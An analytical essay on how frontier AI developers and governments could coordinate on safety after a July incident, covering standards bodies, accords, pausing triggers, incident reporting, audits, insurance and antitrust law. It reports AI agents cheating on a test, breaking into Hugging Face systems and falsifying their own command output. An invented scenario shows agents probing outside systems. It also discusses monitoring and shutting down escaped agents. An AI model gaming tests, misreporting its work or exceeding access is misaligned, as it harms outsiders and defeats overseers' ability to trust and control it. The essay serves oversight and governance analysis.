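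Including everyone would create a different problem if the largest companies wrote the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to letting his largest competitors write the rules, not to having rules. The founders of the Authority could answer some of this criticism by giving small developers votes on the standards and basing fees on company size.

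Enforcement is the least settled part of the plan. FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises, can fine brokers or bar them from the business. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that nobody has set out what the new body could do to a company that broke its rules. Without penalties, the new body could end up like Responsible Care.

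The three companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight, and the White House had drafted an executive order to create one. 李 writes that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it in public. Stan reports that it lacked support inside the administration, which is compatible with 李's account. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was unimpressed by the result and told The Information that companies and officials sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation.

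### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's xAI. NDTV Profit reported that Trump described the accord as "morally binding" but that it has no legal force. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed the executive order, so they may have accepted the accord because it was not legally binding. Three of the signatories, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, are not among the planners of the Standards Authority.

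The signatories met officials again on 3 December and set dates for safety measures, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It would also announce by then how it planned to introduce controls, including some to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date.

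Controls like these address the July incident directly, because the agents did their damage during internal tests, before customers could use the model. Many earlier promises focused on what a developer does before releasing a model.

The method comes from corporate accounting, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also relies on internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees. Romano found little evidence that such committees help. Accountants work to detailed common standards, but under the accord each company will hire an auditor before the minimum standards are due. The published milestones include no penalty for missing a date. They also don't require the auditors' findings to be published, so outsiders may not be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

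### The Paris commitments

President Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. They produced a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), names nine governments, including those of Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies.

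Developers who signed promised to be able to shut down their own models, including models in training or internal use, and to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to support tests by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition that a reluctant company could easily cite to refuse them.

The declaration's wording on near misses is weaker still. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information, between companies and with governments, about serious incidents and early signs of serious harm, but they agree only to explore whether a mechanism for this would help. OpenAI's sightings in May were the kind of early sign the text describes, yet the declaration would not require a company that noticed something similar now to tell anyone.

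CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was weak, and it sets no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced. Cohere signed two months after its chief executive complained of a cartel. Smaller developers may find such rules easier to accept when governments and other small companies help write them.

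### Attacks in the autumn

Criminals were also using AI while companies and governments negotiated. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and security firms, most of which saw 30 to 100 percent more attacks in October than a year earlier or in other months of 2026. Specialists blamed AI agents that anyone could obtain, and called the month "Black October". On 29 October, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

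Some security firms had to turn victims away. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, refused as many requests on 29 October as in the first half of the year. The hackers also had trouble keeping up. When one American company agreed to pay a ransom, they replied that they were too busy and would come back to it when they had time.

The survey shows less clearly how much worse the harm became. Rapid7 recorded 41 percent more attacks than before but no increase in critical ones, and Sophos and Huntress saw no rise in cases. The firms sell protection against hackers, so they gain when customers are frightened. Still, they had no obvious reason to turn away paying clients unless they were overwhelmed.

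On 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed a government call to replace encryption that future computers might break, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The National Security Agency had announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had found a new method for attacking the mathematics behind some encryption, though nobody could yet use it in practice.

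This was useful, proactive cooperation. The companies told the government before anyone had exploited the discoveries, kept the details confidential, and recommended a replacement that already existed. The team that repaired DNA screening software worked in much the same way. But warning people about encryption did not require any of the eight companies to slow down or hold back a product. The NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, so organisations probably have time to act.

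### Whether July was a useful warning

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the two reports described the agents' behavior in far more detail than the public usually gets about a private company's mistakes. OpenAI's disclosure made it much harder to argue that contrived experiments were the only place where agents would attack outsiders without being told to.

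The response was also fast. Within ten weeks of the disclosure, two leading developers had promised to admit outside evaluators, three were planning a standards body, and six companies had signed the accord. The Standards Authority is still a plan, but if it opens by April 2027, it will have taken about as long as INPO, which American utilities founded about nine months after an accident that destroyed a reactor.

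Australia's government went beyond promises on 10 November, when it announced that it would legislate to make frontier developers allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly, with significant penalties for those that did not. It has not published a draft law or decided which companies the law would cover. Even so, its ministers proposed a regulator in response to a leak of files, which is evidence against the prediction that governments will act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

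The warning persuaded fewer influential people in the United States. Huang called executives' talk of catastrophe "irresponsible" and suggested it was part of a coordinated campaign. When he took a phone call from Trump on stage at a conference, he thanked the president for "seeing through" the warnings. Nvidia earns more when developers buy more chips, so Huang has a financial interest in the race continuing. But the executives he criticised also have an interest, because rules they helped to write might favour their companies over rivals.

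The sceptics have a reasonable case that does not depend on anyone's motives. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards and given them hacking tasks, many of which they could not solve. The agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than cause harm, and Hugging Face's staff stopped them. One could conclude that ordinary security worked and that OpenAI needed better test facilities, not a new regulator.

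This underestimates what went wrong. Hugging Face's defences worked only after the agents had gained extensive access to its systems, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, more than a week after the attack began. Developers will also have to keep testing dangerous abilities with safeguards relaxed, because they can't measure those abilities otherwise. As models improve, the same kind of mistake will become more dangerous.

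An accident may also be too small to change much. Three Mile Island frightened every American utility, because the public might have turned against all of them. Hugging Face, the main victim in July, responded by calling for more openness and collaboration, and Nvidia agreed in September to buy it. Developers lost some time and reputation, but there is little sign that customers left. The July incident seems to have worried developers enough to accept auditors and evaluators, but not enough to accept a limit on how fast they build.

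The new rules may also address only the last accident. The accord's controls are aimed at models that misbehave inside the six companies. They would not have prevented the October attacks if, as the security firms believe, criminals were using freely available agents. The open letter of 27 August had already warned about such attacks.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Some of her team's findings make this worry understandable. Greenblatt reports that agents had falsified the output of their own commands in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. The fakes were simple tests and easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A more capable model might leave a record that looked normal, so its developer could have a similar incident without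 finding out.

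## How AI developers could organise cooperation in advance

American utilities founded INPO about nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. That was quick compared with other industries, but AI can change a good deal in nine months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. Suppose the best model could do a task that takes a programmer eight hours when developers started to organise. At that rate, if they took nine months to found an institute, the best model by then would be able to do a task that takes about 38 hours. Even with a doubling time of seven months, it would be able to do one that takes almost 20 hours.

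METR counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time, which is not good enough for much real work. The measure covers only software tasks, and it doesn't capture how likely a model is to misbehave, how well its developer controls it or how many people can use it. A fivefold increase in task length therefore need not mean a fivefold increase in danger. Felstead also notes that Anthropic, whose own data show a similar trend, accepts that growth may level off.

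AI is developing so quickly that detailed limits written for this year's models may be out of date before developers sign them. An agreement about who reports to whom, who runs the tests and who can order a halt should last longer. Developers could settle those procedures now and put the limits in an annex that a technical committee revises every few months. This would follow Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

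### Deciding beforehand when to stop

A company about to release a model is badly placed to decide how much danger is too much, so several proposals fix the stopping point in advance. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises the plan for "coordinated pausing" that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test each model for dangerous abilities.
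2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or deploying similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models. Nobody publishes related research.
4. During the pause, researchers study the ability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the developers reach agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise pauses among AI developers. Developers could promise nothing and respond to public pressure, sign a contract with one another, or each sign a separate contract with the same auditor. A government could also make pausing compulsory.

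More recent proposals use capability checkpoints. The law firm Holland & Knight gives an example in its analysis of Amodei's September essay. If a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would need specified safety certificates before training it further or releasing it. A checkpoint can apply to each company separately, so a developer whose model is far below the threshold can keep working, whereas under coordinated pausing one company's failed test stops everyone with a similar model. Amodei also suggested limiting the inputs to AI progress, including computing power and the use of AI to improve AI.

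Anthropic said in mid-2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. It added that a credible pause needs clear terms for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. An open letter in 2023 asked all developers to stop their largest training runs for six months, but it left out most of these terms. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but according to Felstead no developer paused.

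The main weakness of any trigger is the test behind it. If six developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 71 percent chance that a false alarm will stop all six within the year. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm the result would cut that to about 6 percent. But a confirming test makes it easier to miss a real danger. If each test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, requiring both will catch only 81 percent.

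A company also has a reason to test less rigorously if failure will halt its work, and the agents in the July incident tried to cheat on their test. Both are good reasons to have outsiders run the tests. Triggers are still worth having, because without one the company must make the same judgement with the same poor evidence when it has most to lose by stopping.

### Who receives reports of near misses

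Triggers only cover dangers that someone has thought to test for. Near misses can reveal others. Felstead lists sharing incidents and near misses as one way developers can cooperate, because it lets one company learn from another's failures. The Frontier Model Forum's members have a channel for sharing some of this information, but they choose what to send, and companies run the Forum.

In aviation, pilots report to NASA and receive limited immunity, which suggests a better design. An office for AI reports would need engineers who understand the technology, and it should have no power to penalise developers and no products to sell. It could be part of a government institute or a publicly funded non-profit. It should accept reports from employees as well as companies, because a manager may decide not to report an embarrassing event.

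Reports would be harder to anonymise in AI than in aviation. The United States has thousands of airline pilots, so removing a name usually hides who made the mistake. With only half a dozen frontier AI developers, the others might guess which one was responsible from a few technical details. A report of how agents escaped from a test could also help someone cause another escape. The office would have to restrict the details until developers had fixed the problem, as the team that repaired DNA screening did.

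Immunity is also riskier in AI than in aviation. The FAA can learn of a pilot's violation from radar, but most near misses at an AI company happen on its own computers, where nobody else can see them. A company might report something only when it expected to be caught, or report everything to avoid penalties. The protection should therefore cover prompt reports of inadvertent mistakes, while companies should still have to report harm to outsiders by a deadline and face penalties for it. This would answer part of the Frontier Model Forum's objection to compulsory reports, because companies would not have to report every near miss. Auditors could check for omissions by comparing a company's reports with its internal records.

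### What auditors should be able to see

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. They might read records of safety decisions, interview staff and study models that the company uses only internally.

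The more demanding levels 3 and 4 are not feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. A level 2 audit would probably cover the quality of a company's safeguards, which OpenAI excluded from the outside investigation of the July attack.

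An audit of a fast-changing system can become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to let the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review, and software would monitor whatever changes fastest. Auditors would thoroughly examine slower-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals.

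Auditors may also be lenient with a company that pays them and can replace them. The proposed safeguards include standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems. The plan could bring those organisations more business, though it would also subject them to more scrutiny.

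The results of certification under Responsible Care are discouraging. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and the auditors they propose would do much more than check that a company has procedures. But there are few qualified auditors, and quickly training many more could lower their quality. A company must also face some consequence if it ignores the auditors' findings.

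### A regulator or an insurer

A self-regulatory organisation could impose that consequence if it had legal powers like FINRA's. Congress could give an AI body such powers by requiring every developer of sufficiently capable models to join, and by putting the body under a regulator that could overrule it. Members' fees would pay for specialists a government agency might struggle to hire, and the body could revise its rules faster than Congress could revise a law.

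This seems unlikely to happen soon. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what President Trump called "tremendous self-policing". However, a White House task force is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, and liability could make insurance useful.

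Insurance can make safety worse, because a company takes less care when someone else will pay for its mistakes. Insurers try to counter this by charging careless companies more, inspecting them, making them pay part of any loss and refusing to cover those that break the rules. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when these efforts outweigh the harm. He finds that insurance has the most potential to improve safety where catastrophic accidents would hurt people other than the company's customers, since customers can at least take their business elsewhere.

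A serious AI accident can cost more than the developer is worth. Suppose a developer could pay at most $20 billion and runs a 1 percent yearly risk of an accident that would cost outsiders $200 billion. A precaution that halves the risk for $300 million a year would save outsiders an expected $1 billion a year but save the developer only $100 million, so the developer has no financial reason to pay for it. If the law made the developer buy $100 billion of liability insurance, the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected claims by $500 million a year. The insurer could then offer a discount larger than the cost of the precaution.

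Trout thinks that insurers would not play this role without government help. Insurers competing for customers may set prices too low and inspect too little, and ordinary policies often exclude catastrophes. He proposes a narrow legal requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a single specialised mutual that they own together. The rules would bar a developer from setting up its own insurer. Members would then have the same reason as nuclear utilities to insist on inspections. A broad requirement covering many small risks would help less.

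Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund his research. One objection to his plan is that nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe. He answers it partly with case studies of how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. A harder problem is that six developers might run similar models with the same flaw, so several could make huge claims at once. Insurance also can't help with the existential risks Bostrom described, because money paid afterwards would be useless. Insurance could supplement a regulator but not replace one.

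### Plans for an emergency

The oil industry's experience suggests that developers should make cheap, general preparations before they buy specialised equipment. An AI developer could keep an up-to-date record of where each model is running and what systems it can reach. It could also keep logs that its agents cannot alter, and test whether it can shut down a large group of agents quickly.

Other preparations require several companies to work together. Legal worries hampered the experts who came to help BP, so AI developers could sign confidentiality agreements now. They could also exchange contacts who can be reached at night and decide who settles disagreements. These arrangements should include cloud companies, which own many of the computers involved. Victims, such as Hugging Face in July, also need a way to reach the right developer.

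The Frontier Model Forum already recommends written plans and contacts, but a plan that nobody has practised may fail. An exercise like the offshore industry's capping drill could test whether developers can find and stop a group of escaped agents. Shutting down a model works only while its developer controls the computers it runs on. If thieves have copied it, or the developer has released it for anyone to download, the plan has to focus on protecting likely targets.

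### What antitrust law allows

Nearly every arrangement described so far involves competitors talking to one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal in themselves, whatever the companies' reasons.

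If Google tells Microsoft about a way to bypass its safeguards, both remain free to build and sell what they like. A pacing agreement is legally riskier because the companies promise to develop or release less than they otherwise would, which a court could treat as an output restriction. Holland & Knight expects courts to be much more favourable to companies that invest jointly in safety research but each set their own timetables.

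Felstead applies this distinction to the versions of coordinated pausing. A company that pauses alone under public pressure runs little antitrust risk, because it has made no agreement with a competitor. A contract between developers carries considerable risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still suppress another's output. Pausing because the law requires it breaks no antitrust rule. Commitments, verification and penalties make a private pause more likely to hold, but they also prove that there was an agreement.

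A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and a successful plaintiff can collect three times its damages.

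The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they filed in the federal court for Northern California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to a slowdown that would make subscriptions less valuable, and that they did so largely on 12 September, when the other executives publicly endorsed the essay.

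The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers said competition made it too hard for any one company to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking the government for rules or an exemption. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, especially since nobody has signed a limit, but the lawsuit could uncover private discussions. The companies had not responded by 19 September, and there was no public sign of a ruling by early December.

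Officials doubt that developers need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. A legal analysis on Mondaq collects their statements from September. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading developers wanted to keep rivals out. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, thought existing law had room for safety cooperation and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, their predecessors under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption.

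Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that companies sharing technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to have antitrust problems. The statement covered information such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output or business plans. By analogy, AI developers could probably share reports of incidents, weaknesses and misuse without antitrust problems. They could rely on the statement much less if they coordinated how fast they build models or when they release them.

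Developers still lack up-to-date guidance on which kinds of cooperation antitrust law allows. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked that the new version explicitly protect joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed antitrust experts and found that most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. The agencies do not seem to have issued any by then.

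Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan and say whether it would object. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that such existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. But official guidance can't stop customers or state governments from suing. Felstead argued in Lawfare in March that even a perceived risk can deter cautious companies, and suggested that Congress copy the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

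The Y2K exemption of 1998 is another possible model for a narrow, temporary law, but it excluded agreements to fix output, so copying it would not legalise a pacing agreement. Developers could reasonably begin with reports, joint tests and audits under existing law. If they want binding limits on the pace of progress, the safest course is to ask governments to impose them. Altman seems to agree about starting now. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption.

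### Whether the leaders would shut out their rivals

Ferguson's remark about moats resembles Aidan Gomez's complaint that the largest American developers were forming a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, though it also proposes a way to structure safety talks. One expert who answered the Chamber of Commerce warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety rules.

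This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. An audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1 percent of revenue from a developer with $20 billion in revenue and 20 percent from one with $100 million. The large developer's engineers may believe the audit is necessary, and they will write the standard around methods their company already uses. A small developer with a different but equally safe method would have to change its method or persuade its competitors to accept it.

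The analysis on Mondaq recommends that companies define the cooperation narrowly, exchange as little commercially sensitive information as possible and keep making their own business decisions. It also recommends that they adopt rules on participation and governance, and check whether the arrangement would exclude anyone. Besides giving small developers votes and basing fees on company size, the body could let rejected companies appeal to someone independent.

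The body should also base its requirements on what a model can do, so that a small company is exempt from most of them only if its model is harmless. Gomez and Ferguson have a good argument against letting the leading companies decide who may compete, but it doesn't justify exempting their rivals from tests. If a government agency had to approve the final standards, as Brundage and colleagues propose for auditing, the leading companies would lose much of their control over who competes. Large companies can lobby agencies too, but an agency can at least hear objections from people outside the industry.

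Sharing warnings raises little of this concern, as long as everyone who needs a warning receives it. Alerting only the leading companies would make their models safer but leave their rivals exposed, which would harm competition and safety.

### One near miss, from report to repair

This example is invented. One Monday, an engineer at a developer called Alder notices that agents in a hacking test have been reaching the internet through a server that supplies software updates. They have only downloaded some manuals. Her manager thinks this is minor, but the rules let employees write directly to the reporting office, and she does so that evening.

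On Tuesday an analyst from the office phones Alder, which sends its logs. Alder won't face a penalty, because the mistake was inadvertent and the report was prompt. The analyst treats the report as urgent because other developers use the same kind of server. On Wednesday the office sends a two-page alert to every developer that runs such tests, including those that had no part in setting up the scheme. The alert explains how to find the gap and close it temporarily, but leaves out Alder's name, its model's test scores and its release plans.

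By Friday, two of the other five developers have found the same gap. At one of them, Birch, agents have used it to try passwords on another company's website. Birch consults its emergency plan, stops the agents and calls the website's owner, who finds no damage. Because the agents tried to enter an outside system without authorisation, rules approved by a government regulator require Birch to suspend hacking tests on the model involved until an auditor confirms that it has closed the gap. Birch can continue its other work.

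The following Wednesday, engineers from the six developers meet with an antitrust lawyer present. They agree to keep a copy of the updates inside each test network so that agents no longer need an outside connection. Before every test, a program will try to reach the internet and cancel the test if it succeeds. Each company still decides for itself what to build and when to release it. Over the next month, auditors check the repair at all six companies, and the developers' mutual insurer makes the repair a condition of cover. The office then publishes an account without names.

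The developers agree on a fix nine days after the first report. OpenAI had about six weeks' warning before the attack on Hugging Face, so a system this fast would have left roughly a month to install the fix. But the outcome depends on one engineer recognising what she saw, and the reporting at Davis-Besse failed at that step.
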